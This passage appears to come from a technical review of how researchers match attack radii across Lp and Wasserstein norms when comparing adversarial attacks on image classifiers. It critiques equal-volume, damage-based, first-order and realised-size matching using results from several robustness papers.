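The paper's derivation differs from the one above in two places. First, it takes the volume of the L-infinity ball to be r^d instead of (2r)^d, which halves the resulting L2 radius. Second, it multiplies by √π instead of dividing when solving for ρ, which makes the radius π times too large. Together, these errors increase the radius by a factor of π/2, from 13.62 to 21.39. They don't affect the measured accuracies, because the attacks ran at stated L2 radii. But the largest of those radii, 4, matches an L-infinity radius of 0.29 on MNIST, whereas the paper's formula would give 0.19.

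### Equal volumes with almost nothing in common

In two dimensions, an L2 ball (a circle) and an L-infinity ball (a square) with the same centre and area share about 91% of that area. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019) proved in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* that the shared fraction of equal-volume balls tends to zero as the dimension grows, so the two-dimensional figure does not carry over to images.

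The proof treats the fraction of the L-infinity ball's volume that lies inside the L2 ball as the probability that a random point in the L-infinity ball is also in the L2 ball. If the L-infinity ball has radius 1, each coordinate of the point is uniform between −1 and 1 and its square averages 1/3, so the point's squared length is close to d/3. The point is also in the L2 ball only if its squared length is at most the square of the matched radius, about 0.234d. On CIFAR-10, the squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 17, and the limit is 722. A sum of thousands of independent terms almost never falls that far below its mean, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that it does shrinks exponentially with d.

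The limit holds, but the bounds that Araujo and colleagues report for image datasets are far too strong. Their proof uses 2/3 as the average square of a coordinate, which is the integral of x² from −1 to 1. Dividing by the length of the interval gives the correct value, 1/3. Their numbers can be reproduced only by also using the L2 radius in place of its square. The last column corrects both errors and includes the factor of 2 in the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality.

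| Dataset | Coordinates | Reported bound on the shared part | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10⁻¹⁴⁴ | about 10⁻⁶ |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ | about 10⁻²⁶ |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 10⁻²⁸⁹⁴⁶ | about 10⁻¹²⁸⁴ |

An overlap of one millionth is still negligible, so the correction doesn't support the idea that balls of equal volume allow similar changes. A random point in the L2 ball around a CIFAR-10 image exceeds the L-infinity limit in about 120 of its values, or about 4%.

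### Where attacks land

Araujo and colleagues also ran PGD on CIFAR-10, with radii of about 0.03 for L-infinity and 0.8 for L2, which are close to equal volume. None of the L2 perturbations lay in the L-infinity ball. Their largest single change averaged 0.075 on an ordinary network, and 0.2 on one trained to withstand L-infinity attacks. The L-infinity perturbations had average L2 lengths of 1.4 on the ordinary network and 1.64 on one trained against L2 attacks, well beyond the L2 radius. (The printed table places all of these inside the L2 ball, which the lengths rule out and the text contradicts, so two of its rows have probably changed places.)

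They say this separation is why training against one norm protects poorly against the other, but their accuracies suggest a milder conclusion. Both attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0%. The network trained against L-infinity kept 43% accuracy under L-infinity attack and 37% under L2 attack, and the one trained against L2 kept 52% under L2 attack and 37% under L-infinity attack. Each network lost some protection when the norm changed, but most of it carried over to perturbations outside its training ball. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the shared volume, but it doesn't rule out robustness.

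The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the shortest L2 perturbation that fools the model, gave a very different overlap. Against the ordinary network, 70% of its adversarial examples lay in the intersection of the two balls, which has at most about 10⁻²⁶ of the volume of either ball. The attack stops close to the original image, where the balls overlap. For a network trained against L-infinity attacks, the share fell to 29%.

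Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, measured overlaps for three norms using PGD on normally trained networks. Their radii don't give balls of equal volume. On CIFAR-10 the radii are 2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L-infinity, and on MNIST they are 1, 0.3 and 0.1, in the same order.

| Adversarial examples that also lie in another ball | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTS | CIFAR-10 |
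|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 examples in the L-infinity ball | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L1 examples in the L2 ball | 4.5% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| L2 examples in the L-infinity ball | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 16.0% |
| L2 examples in the L1 ball | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity examples in the L1 or L2 ball | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, about 98% of the L1 ball's volume is inside the L-infinity ball at the CIFAR-10 radii, ignoring the limits on pixel values. A random L1 perturbation would therefore nearly always satisfy the L-infinity limit, but none of the perturbations that PGD found did. For the L2 ball, about 96% of the volume is inside the L-infinity ball, but only 16% of the adversarial examples are.

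### Volume and an attacker who chooses

Attackers search for effective perturbations rather than drawing them at random. The corners of an L1 ball, where the whole change goes into one value, take up almost none of its volume, but L1 attacks move towards them because concentrated changes have more effect within the same L1 limit. L-infinity attacks similarly move towards the corners of the cube.

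In the same 2015 paper, Fawzi and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier on inputs with d coordinates, random noise must be longer than the shortest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d before it changes many labels. With 3,072 coordinates, their bound implies that the noise must be at least 17 times as long as that perturbation to change the label more than 1% of the time.

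Suppose the flat decision boundary of such a classifier passes halfway between the centre of an L2 ball and the ball's surface. An exact attack always succeeds, even though less than 10⁻¹⁶⁶ of the ball's volume lies beyond the boundary, by the same paper's bound on random directions. The attack would still succeed if the ball's volume were halved or doubled.

Matching the balls by volume at least avoids fixing the ranking in advance, because neither ball contains the other. For small perturbations, it multiplies the L2 attack's advantage by 0.484 relative to radii at which the L2 ball just encloses the L-infinity ball. For normally distributed gradient entries, this reduces the factor from 1.25 to 0.61, making the L-infinity attack stronger, but the L2 attack is still stronger by a factor of 4.8 if 1% of the entries carry the whole gradient. The ranking therefore depends on the model, as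 it should, but equal volume is not in itself a reason to call the comparison fair.

The certified results of Wong and colleagues in 2018 suggest how uneven comparisons between norms can be. Their method gives an upper limit on the error that any attack in the ball could cause. On MNIST, this limit was between 4.2% and 6.5% for single networks trained for an L-infinity radius of 0.1, and about 56% for those trained for the supposedly equivalent L2 radius of 1.58. Some of that gap comes from the L2 radius being too large for equal volume, and some may come from looser proofs for L2. On CIFAR-10, the L2 radius was too small for equal volume, but the best L2 limit was still higher, at 41.4% compared with 36.4% for L-infinity.

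### Wasserstein balls have no fixed volume

Under the equal-mass rule of Wu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, the entries of a perturbation add up to zero, so the allowed perturbations lie in a flat slice of input space with one dimension fewer, or three fewer for a colour image (one per channel). This slice has zero volume, just as a line has zero area, so no L-infinity ball with a positive radius can match its volume.

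The normalised distance of Wong, Schmidt and Kolter ignores overall brightness, so their ball has nonzero volume. But the ball also includes dimmed and brightened copies of every image in it, and these add volume unrelated to moving intensity between pixels.

One could instead compare the Wasserstein ball with only the part of the L-infinity ball where total brightness is unchanged. The matching radius then depends on the image, even among images of equal total brightness. For example, if an image is a row of one white and two black pixels, and the black pixels brighten by a and b, the white pixel must darken by a + b. An L-infinity radius of r therefore allows a + b ≤ r, which is a triangle of area r²/2 on a graph of a against b, wherever the white pixel is.

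The total intensity is 1, so a Wasserstein radius of ε allows ε units of transport. If the white pixel is in the middle, both black pixels are one step away, so the limit is a + b ≤ ε and the area is ε²/2. If the white pixel is at one end, the intensity b has to travel two steps, so the limit becomes a + 2b ≤ ε and the area falls to ε²/4. Equal area requires ε = r for the first image and ε = 1.41r for the second. In a real photograph, the volume depends on where all the intensity lies, so each test image would need its own Wasserstein radius.

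## Matching radii by the damage the attack does

To match radii by damage, the experimenter picks a target accuracy and adjusts each attack's radius until the model's accuracy falls to it. People run attacks to learn what they do to a model, so this method treats two radii with the same effect as equal in scale. Largest-norm matching and equal volume instead convert a radius by geometry alone, so they give the same answer whether an attack ruins a model or barely affects it. Matching by damage works for any pair of attacks, including a Wasserstein and an L-infinity attack, because a model's accuracy can be measured under any attack.

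Finding the radius takes repeated runs. If a radius of 0.5 leaves too much accuracy and 1 leaves too little, the next run might use 0.75. Under an exact attack, accuracy never rises as the radius grows, so the search converges. The target accuracy should be well above zero, because once an attack reaches 0%, larger radii give the same result. The two attacks of Araujo and colleagues both left an ordinary network with 0% accuracy, which doesn't show that their radii were comparable.

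### Sparse and smooth perturbations at equal accuracy

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) used this rule in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* to study how the choice of norm affects the shape of a perturbation. The Lp norm of a perturbation δ is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), for any p ≥ 1. They varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and, for each combination of model, dataset and p, chose the radius that lowered test accuracy to one third of its clean value.

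Setting the target as a fraction of clean accuracy gives every model the same attack success rate (ASR), about 67%. A model with 90% clean accuracy falls to 30%, and one with 60% falls to 20%. If both fell to 30%, their ASRs would be 67% and 50%. Duhme and colleagues don't list their radii, so readers can't compare them with those from other rules.

The study covers nine image classifiers. Five are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-16 and VGG-19), and four are transformers, which split it into patches (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32, Swin-T v2 and Swin-S v2). The group took versions pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets, one of flower photographs and one of German traffic signs. They also made adversarially trained versions, for which three quarters of each training batch consisted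 of adversarial examples with p drawn at random between 1 and 2.

For p above 1 they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW), an attack that avoids projection. Each step treats the loss as a linear function of the pixels and finds the allowed perturbation that raises this function most. Apart from the limits on pixel values, the change to value i is then proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p − 1)), where g is the gradient. A value with half the gradient of another changes half as much when p = 2, a quarter as much when p = 1.5, about a tenth as much when p = 1.3 and about a millionth as much when p = 1.05. Lowering p therefore concentrates each step on the values with the largest gradients. AFW can't run at exactly p = 1, so they used L1-APGD there, a version of PGD for the L1 ball, and added an AFW run at p = 1.01 for comparison.

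Two measures of sparsity describe how unevenly a perturbation spreads its change. One is the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. The other is the Hoyer measure,

(√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1),

where N is the number of values. It is 0 when all values change equally and 1 when only one changes. Duhme and colleagues preferred these to a count of altered pixels, on the grounds that nobody can see very small changes. They also devised three measures of smoothness. Two of them smooth the perturbation, by Gaussian blur or by removing high frequencies, and measure how much this alters it. The third estimates each pixel from its neighbours and measures the error.

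Averaged over models and datasets, smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p rose, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, but it peaked near 1.3 rather than at p = 1. For convolutional networks, the best compromise between the two was at about p = 1.3, with or without adversarial training. For transformers, the best value was mostly between 1.4 and 1.5 but varied more, and for Swin-T v2 it moved from 1.3 to 1.7 after adversarial training. Duhme and colleagues conclude that L1 and L2 are usually poor choices for an attack that should be both sparse and smooth, and that values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 are better.

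The scoring partly guarantees the first half of that conclusion. They scale each measure to the range from 0 to 1, then choose the p whose worst score is highest. If the lowest value of each measure becomes 0, and smoothness is lowest at p = 1 while sparsity is lowest at p = 2, then p = 1 and p = 2 both score 0 and almost any p between them scores higher. The location of the best p is more informative, but it also depends on having stopped at p = 2.

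The smoothness measures also depend on the perturbation's size. Halving every entry halves the deviations they count, so the perturbation scores as smoother, though its Gini and Hoyer scores don't change. Perturbations that result in equal accuracy can still differ in size. Among those that raise a linear loss by a given amount, the L2 attack finds the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Some of the gain in smoothness towards p = 2 may therefore come from smaller perturbations, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them to a common length before measuring smoothness.

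The matching rule also affects the pixel counts, because it gives a larger radius to a model that resists an attack, and no pixel value can change by more than 1. An L1 attack with a radius of 500 has to alter at least 500 values to use its whole budget. Near p = 1, attacks on the transformers changed a large share of the pixels, and attacks on adversarially trained models changed almost all of them. Duhme and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training protects particularly well against sparse attacks, but some of the spreading would happen even if the model had no special resistance to sparse changes.

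### What remains to compare

With the ASR fixed in advance, a study can still compare the perturbations' shape, their size in a common norm, how visible they are to people, and the computing time each attack needed. It can also compare transfer by running the attacks at radii matched on one model and measuring how often each kind of altered image fools a second model.

Matched radii are specific to the model. *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (Pasque, Teska and colleagues, 2024) reports errors in three norms for networks that share most of their layers, so we can see how far a match on one network holds for another. The paper's proposed network has a last layer that scores each class using a distance defined in tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum replaces addition. The paper compares it with networks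 whose last layers use ReLU or maxout, two common alternatives, and with one trained by MMR, a method that keeps decision boundaries away from the data.

The L2 radii are √d times the L-infinity radii, as in largest-norm matching, and the L1 radii are twice the L2 radii. For MNIST the radii are 5.6 for L1, 2.8 for L2 and 0.1 for L-infinity. For CIFAR-10 they are 1.74, 0.87 and 4/255.

| Network | Error without attack | L1 attack | L2 attack (PGD) | L-infinity attack (PGD) |
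|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1.0% | 20.9% | 36.4% | 16.4% |
| MNIST, maxout | 0.8% | 56.7% | 92.4% | 39.8% |
| MNIST, tropical | 0.7% | 15.0% | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| MNIST, MMR | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 29.6% | 54.5% | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, tropical | 29.1% | 51.8% | 73.4% | 71.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the L2 and L-infinity errors are within three percentage points of each other for all six networks that Pasque and colleagues tested, including three with adversarial training. Radii that matched the damage of those two attacks on one network could therefore have been used on the others. On MNIST, with the same conversion, the L2 error is more than twice the L-infinity error for the ReLU network. The L1 and L-infinity errors are within five points of each other on that network but 17 points apart on the maxout network. Against MMR, all three attacks have similar errors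 because none of them does much damage.

A damage-matched radius also depends on the search method. Pasque and colleagues ran a second L-infinity attack, SPSA, at the same radius as PGD. SPSA estimates the gradient from random samples. It caused more errors than PGD on the MNIST ReLU network (30.3% against 16.4%) and fewer on the tropical network (3.9% against 8.7%). To do equal damage, PGD would need a larger radius than SPSA on the ReLU network and a smaller one on the tropical network. A study that matches by damage should therefore report the model, the attack and its settings as well as the radius.

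### Calibrating on defended models

Researchers can match the radii on a set of reference models, fix them, and then measure the attacks' success rates on other models. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) did this with adversarially trained networks as the references. Ordinary networks make poor references because they fail at small radii. By the paper's scores, an undefended network averaged only about 4% accuracy over the six chosen L-infinity radii.

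They measure an attack's strength by adversarial training accuracy (ATA). To find ATA(A, ε) for an attack A and a size ε, they trained networks against A at many sizes, attacked each network with A at size ε, and took the highest accuracy. They tried many training sizes because a size somewhat different from ε sometimes works better. The main experiments used ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and covered L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks and five others: an elastic warp, changes to JPEG coefficients, simulated fog, simulated snow, and a patterned noise called Gabor noise.

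The group then chose six sizes for each attack:

1. The smallest is the largest size at which an adversarially trained network does about as well as an ordinary network on clean images, within 3 points of 87%.
2. The upper limit is the first size that pushes an adversarially trained network below 25% accuracy, or that would confuse a person.
3. Between these limits they doubled the size repeatedly and computed ATA each time.
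4. From these sizes they kept the six whose ATA values were closest to the six for L-infinity, by the sum of absolute differences.

For Gabor noise, the ten candidate radii doubled from 6.25 up to 3,200, and the procedure kept 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. The last step matches the damage done to defended models as closely as doubling the radius allows. The next table shows the result for L2 and L-infinity, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

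| L-infinity radius | ATA | L2 radius | ATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 150 | 85.0% |
| 2 | 82.1% | 300 | 83.5% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 600 | 79.6% |
| 8 | 66.9% | 1,200 | 72.6% |
| 16 | 40.1% | 2,400 | 59.1% |
| 32 | 12.9% | 4,800 | 19.9% |

The pairs match less closely at the larger radii, where the L2 attack is weaker by up to 19 points. Fog is a worse match. At its largest size, the reference accuracy is still 64.7%, compared with 12.9% for L-infinity.

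To adjust for such differences, Kang and colleagues divide a model's total accuracy over the six sizes by the total for the reference networks. This is the Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) score:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ),

where Acc(A, εₖ, M) is the accuracy of model M under attack A at size εₖ. Suppose a model keeps 80%, 70%, 50%, 25%, 5% and 0% accuracy at the six L-infinity radii. These add up to 230 and the ATA values to 362.8, so its UAR is 63.4. If it had the same six accuracies against L2, where the ATA values add up to 399.7, it would score 57.5. The L2 score is lower because adversarial training copes better with the chosen L2 radii, which makes the same accuracy less of an achievement. A model that beats the reference networks can score above 100.

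The scores can be compared across norms, unlike raw accuracy at arbitrary radii. A network trained against L-infinity at a radius of 4 scored 72.1 against L-infinity and 73.6 against L2. Raising the training radius to 32 increased the L-infinity score to 88.1 but lowered the L2 score to 41.9. A network trained against L2 at a radius of 2,400 scored 79.6 against L-infinity and 88.5 against L2. In the main comparison, it also had the highest average score over the six attacks other than L-infinity and L2, at 50.7, compared with 42.3 for the best L-infinity-trained network.

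A UAR score is still relative to how well one training method worked in 2019. If adversarial training does badly against an attack because the optimisation is difficult, the ATA values fall and every other model's score against that attack goes up. For example, the group reported trouble training against large L1 and L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10. The scale doesn't change with the model under test, though, because anyone can reuse the published sizes and ATA values.

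### Narrow ranges of size

Another reason the same research group used six sizes is that a comparison at only one or two can give the wrong answer. One of their networks, trained against L2 attacks at a radius of 9,600, seemed to resist small elastic warps well, but its accuracy collapsed at larger sizes. Testing only small warps would have suggested that L2 robustness transfers to warping.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) produced such errors on purpose in a companion paper, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They ran 32 attacks of five types against adversarially trained networks, then left out the small sizes for L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large sizes for L-infinity and L2. In the remaining results, L1 looked stronger than L-infinity, L2 and JPEG, and training against the other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against elastic warps, but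 neither was true over the full range of sizes.

The ATA values from the main paper show how large this effect can be. Over all six sizes, the average ATA is 67.5% for L1 and 60.5% for L-infinity, so L-infinity is somewhat stronger. With only the three largest L1 sizes and the three smallest L-infinity sizes, the averages are 53.8% and 81.0%, and L1 seems much stronger.

A wide range of sizes doesn't determine which size of one attack corresponds to which size of another, because the attacks may strengthen with size at different rates, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore drew only conclusions that would hold under any relabelling of the sizes. For example, training against elastic warps of size 4 or more generally raised accuracy against warps of that size and lowered it against all the other attacks. This compares training sizes with each test attack held fixed, so it needs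 no conversion between norms. When a question can be answered this way, doing so is safer than using any of the matching rules.

### Matching the predicted change in loss

Damage matching takes less computation if the damage is estimated from the loss gradient g. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about Σgᵢδᵢ. The largest increases follow the formulas given earlier for a model's output, r‖g‖₁ for an L-infinity radius of r and ρ‖g‖₂ for an L2 radius of ρ. For an L1 radius of ε₁, the attacker puts the whole change on the input value with the largest gradient in magnitude, which increases the loss by about ε₁‖g‖∞.

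The general rule is that an Lp ball of radius ε allows a gain of ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Mathematicians call ‖g‖_q the dual norm, and Wasserstein balls have one too, of a different form. If both attacks are to have the same predicted effect as the L-infinity attack, then

ρ = r·‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ and ε₁ = r·‖g‖₁/‖g‖∞.

When the gradient entries follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π). So ‖g‖₁ is about dσ√(2/π) and ‖g‖₂ is about σ√d, which gives

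ρ ≈ r√(2d/π) ≈ 0.80·r√d.

At the other extreme, if only one coordinate of g is nonzero, all three norms of g are equal, and so are the radii. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Gradient | Matched L2 radius | Matched L1 radius |
|---|---|---|
| All entries of equal magnitude | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Normally distributed entries | 1.39 | about 21 |
| 1% of entries equal, the rest zero | 0.17 | 0.96 |
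| A single non-zero entry | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The first and last rows are the two radii that largest-norm matching gives, depending on which ball encloses the other. First-order matching uses the model's gradient to choose a radius between them. Working backwards from a conventional pair of radii also shows how spread out the gradient would have to be for them to match. The L2 radius of 0.5 that Croce and Hein pair with an L∞ radius of 8/255 would be a first-order match if the gradient were spread equally over about 8% of the entries, and their L1 radius of 12 would need about 12%.

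This method takes one gradient calculation per image and doesn't fix the ASR, so the ASR can still be reported as a result. But gradients differ between images, so one pair of radii can't match the two attacks on every image. With an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and an L2 radius of 1.39, the attacks have equal predicted effects on an image whose gradient entries are normally distributed. On an image where only 1% of the gradient entries are nonzero, the L2 attack's predicted effect is eight times the L-infinity attack's.

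The prediction also concerns loss at small radii, whereas damage means changed labels. The two agree for a classifier with a flat decision boundary if g is the gradient of the gap between the true label's score and its rival's. In that case, an attack succeeds when ε‖g‖_q exceeds the gap. Curved boundaries and limits on pixel values make the two disagree as the radius grows. Pasque and colleagues note that adversarial training makes the boundary near natural images closer to linear, so the approximation may hold over larger radii for networks trained this way.

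The ATA values of Kang and colleagues provide a rough check on the conversion factors. For each L-infinity radius, interpolating between their L2 sizes gives the L2 radius with the same reference accuracy, and the ratio of the two radii is a conversion factor. The last row covers L-infinity radii from 1 to 16 on ImageNet and from 2 to 16 on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | L2 ÷ L-infinity radius, ImageNet (150,528 values) | L2 ÷ L-infinity radius, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) |
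|---|---|---|
| Enclosing ball | 388 | 55 |
| First-order, normally distributed gradient | 310 | 44 |
| Equal volume | 188 | 27 |
| Equal ATA, interpolated | 180 to 210 | 31 to 46 |

Equal volume comes close on ImageNet, but probably by chance, since on CIFAR-10 it is too low at every radius in the range. On CIFAR-10, the factor in the last row stays between 31 and 33 for L-infinity radii of 2 to 8, then rises to about 46 at 16, so a conversion that does equal damage at one radius may not do so at twice that radius. These factors don't measure how concentrated any one network's gradient is, because each ATA value can come from a different network.

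## Matching the perturbations that attacks actually produce

The radius sets the maximum size of a perturbation, but an attack may return a smaller one. Two attacks with the same radius may return perturbations of very different sizes. Realised-size matching therefore compares attacks by the measured size of their perturbations, regardless of the radius each one ran at.

The measurement still needs a norm, and one norm is rarely enough. Take again the two changes to a mid-grey 32 × 32 image from the comparison of radii of 0.1:

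| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 pixels each pass all their intensity to a neighbour | 102 | 7.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| The left half darkens by 0.1 and the right half brightens by 0.1 | 102 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

These two perturbations have the same realised L1 norm. The first is larger in L2 and L-infinity, but the second is sixteen times as large as the first in Wasserstein distance.

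### One bound, three sizes

The case for measuring the size that perturbations actually reach came from work on transfer attacks, in which the attacker crafts a perturbation on one model (the surrogate) and uses it on another (the victim) whose gradients are unknown. Researchers usually compare these attacks under a fixed L-infinity bound. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, argued that this hides a large difference in strength. They measured the root-mean-square change, √(‖δ‖₂²/N), where N is the number of values in the image. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and a bound of 16, this can be at most 16. It was about 7 for PGD and about 12 for two variants of PGD with momentum, which average the gradient over past steps. It was 16 for the one-step attack, which moves every value to the limit at once.

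Chen and colleagues attribute PGD's low figure to sparse gradients, which are large at a few pixels and small at most others. But PGD steps use only the sign of each gradient entry, so the cause may instead be that many signs flip from step to step and the moves cancel. Momentum would make the signs steadier.

For an image of 224 × 224 × 3 values on a scale from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square change of 7/255 has an L2 length of 10.7. The L2 ball that encloses the L-infinity ball has a radius of 24.3, so largest-norm matching overstates the length of PGD's perturbation by a factor of 2.3. The factor was smaller in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Araujo and colleagues, where the length of PGD's perturbations was over 80% of the enclosing ball's radius.

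To test whether perturbation size affects transfer, Chen and colleagues ran seven optimisers: plain gradient descent, momentum, Nesterov momentum, three members of the Adam family, and M-SVAG. They attacked four surrogate models on 1,000 ImageNet images, leaving out those the surrogate misclassified, and measured the average error of nine victim models, three of them adversarially trained.

In the first experiment each attack stopped when the surrogate's loss reached a set level. The Adam family made the largest perturbations and transferred best, while the two momentum methods made the smallest and transferred worst. This reverses the usual order of momentum and plain PGD, probably because momentum reached the target loss sooner and so stopped sooner. Realised size depends on the stopping rule as well as the optimiser. (The paper gives the usual target as 0.03. As a cross-entropy for the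 true label, that would mean the surrogate was 97% sure of the right answer, so the figure presumably refers to some other form of the loss.)

They then added a term to the objective that rewards longer perturbations, and again stopped the attacks at the same cross-entropy. Transfer improved for every optimiser on every surrogate. Finally, they tuned the attacks and stopped them at a root-mean-square change of 15. For each surrogate, almost all the optimisers then had nearly the same success rate.

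The second experiment is the better evidence that size matters, because it varies size deliberately. The third is less conclusive than it looks, because a root-mean-square change of 15 under a bound of 16 requires at least 84% of the values to change by more than 8. All seven attacks therefore produce perturbations near the corners of the same box, which differ mainly in their signs. The attacks might still transfer differently at a size of 7, where the change can be distributed across the values in more ways.

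The seven attacks differ only in their optimiser. Other transfer methods average gradients over shifted, resized or rescaled copies of the image, and the experiments don't show whether their advantage would disappear if the perturbations were the same size. The success rates are also the victim models' raw error rates, so they include images that the models misclassify without any attack.

Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the L2 size of perturbations equal across attacks within the L-infinity bound, and reporting that size. Reporting it takes almost no extra work.

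### Capping each coordinate within an L1 budget

An L1 budget has the opposite gap, since it leaves open how concentrated the change is. Shirian and colleagues asked how much of an L1 attack's success depends on large changes to single values. They kept the budget B and added a cap c on every coordinate, so the allowed set is

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The cap has no effect when c = 1. With B = 4 and c = 8/255, an attack on CIFAR-10 must change at least 128 of the 3,072 values to use its whole budget.

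The attack enforces both limits at every step, by projecting to the nearest allowed point. Away from the ends of the pixel range, the projection of a proposed perturbation v is

zᵢ = sign(vᵢ) · min(c, max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0)).

If clipping alone brings v within the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise a bisection search finds the λ at which the absolute changes add up to B.

A small example shows why the attack has to apply the cap during the search. Let v = (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.05), B = 0.4 and c = 0.2. The joint projection uses λ = 0.15 and gives (0.2, 0.15, −0.05, 0), which uses the full budget of 0.4. An ordinary L1 projection gives (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0), and clipping that to 0.2 afterwards gives (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0). This leaves a quarter of the budget unused, and the attack can no longer use it on other coordinates.

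The loss from clipping is much worse in practice. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, L1-APGD, the version of PGD for the L1 ball, had an ASR of 47% when its finished perturbations were clipped, 45 points lower than when the attack respected the cap throughout. FMN, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, had an ASR of 4% with clipping and about 92% with the joint projection. This is probably because FMN's perturbations only just cross the decision boundary, so removing any part of them makes the attack fail.

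The main experiment covers six ordinary networks, two each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Shirian and colleagues ran L1-APGD, FMN and a third attack, SLIDE, which steps along only the largest gradient entries. That makes 18 settings, with B = 4 on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet. In each they tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and picked the tightest that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's ASR. The results for L1-APGD were:

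| Dataset and network | Selected cap | ASR without cap | ASR with cap | Fall in median peak change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8/255 | 96.9% | 93.0% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 97.5% | 93.9% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 97% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% |

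Across all 18 settings, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while its largest single change fell by 80%. The selection rule largely guarantees the 97%, since it accepts only caps that keep at least 95% of an attack's success. The tightness of the caps is more informative. None was above 32/255, and the median was 8/255. SLIDE generally needed looser caps than L1-APGD, perhaps because it steps along so few coordinates.

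Spread also increased. Shirian and colleagues measure it by effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when k values change by the same amount and the rest don't change. Median effective support rose by 177%.

### Rerunning the attack at the size it used

A capped attack might look gentler only because it uses less of its budget. To test this, Shirian and colleagues measured the L1 size of each successful capped perturbation, then reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its budget. This is the cleanest form of realised-size matching because it matches sizes image by image. They ran the test on two of the six networks, with two of the three attacks.

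| Dataset and attack | Median peak, capped | Median peak, uncapped rerun | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1-APGD | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.125 | 0.285 | 55 | 38 |
| ImageNet, L1-APGD | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,770 | 215 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 0.031 | 0.154 | 981 | 502 |

Two perturbations of equal L1 size, made by the same algorithm for the same image, can differ almost thirtyfold in their largest change, so a smaller L1 size doesn't explain the difference in shape. With the cap, the median largest change equals the cap in all four rows, so the cap was still limiting the attacks.

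Results varied more among adversarially trained networks. On one trained against L1 attacks, a cap of 32/255 still kept 95% of L1-APGD's success. On two trained against L-infinity attacks, no cap in the range kept that much, which makes sense if that training had removed their weakness to small changes. On one of these two, a cap of 4/255 kept 95% of SLIDE's success, but SLIDE had succeeded on only about 44 images.

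### Success that rises as the cap tightens

In the ImageNet transformer row above, the capped attack has a higher ASR than the uncapped one. The gap is wider at a looser cap of 32/255, where the capped attack reaches 78.75% and the uncapped one 63.50%. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped optimiser must have missed adversarial examples inside its own set.

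L1-APGD missed at least 122 of the 800 images. FMN, a different attack with the same budget and no cap, reached 76% on the same network, which also suggests that L1-APGD's search was weak. It is less clear why a cap would help. An uncapped L1 step can put much of the budget on a few values, and a search that starts this way may not easily spread it out again.

The weak baseline also affects the headline figure. For this network, the selected cap of 4/255 keeps 106% of the measured uncapped ASR but only 85% of the best ASR that any cap achieved, so it would have failed the 95% test if compared with that best ASR.

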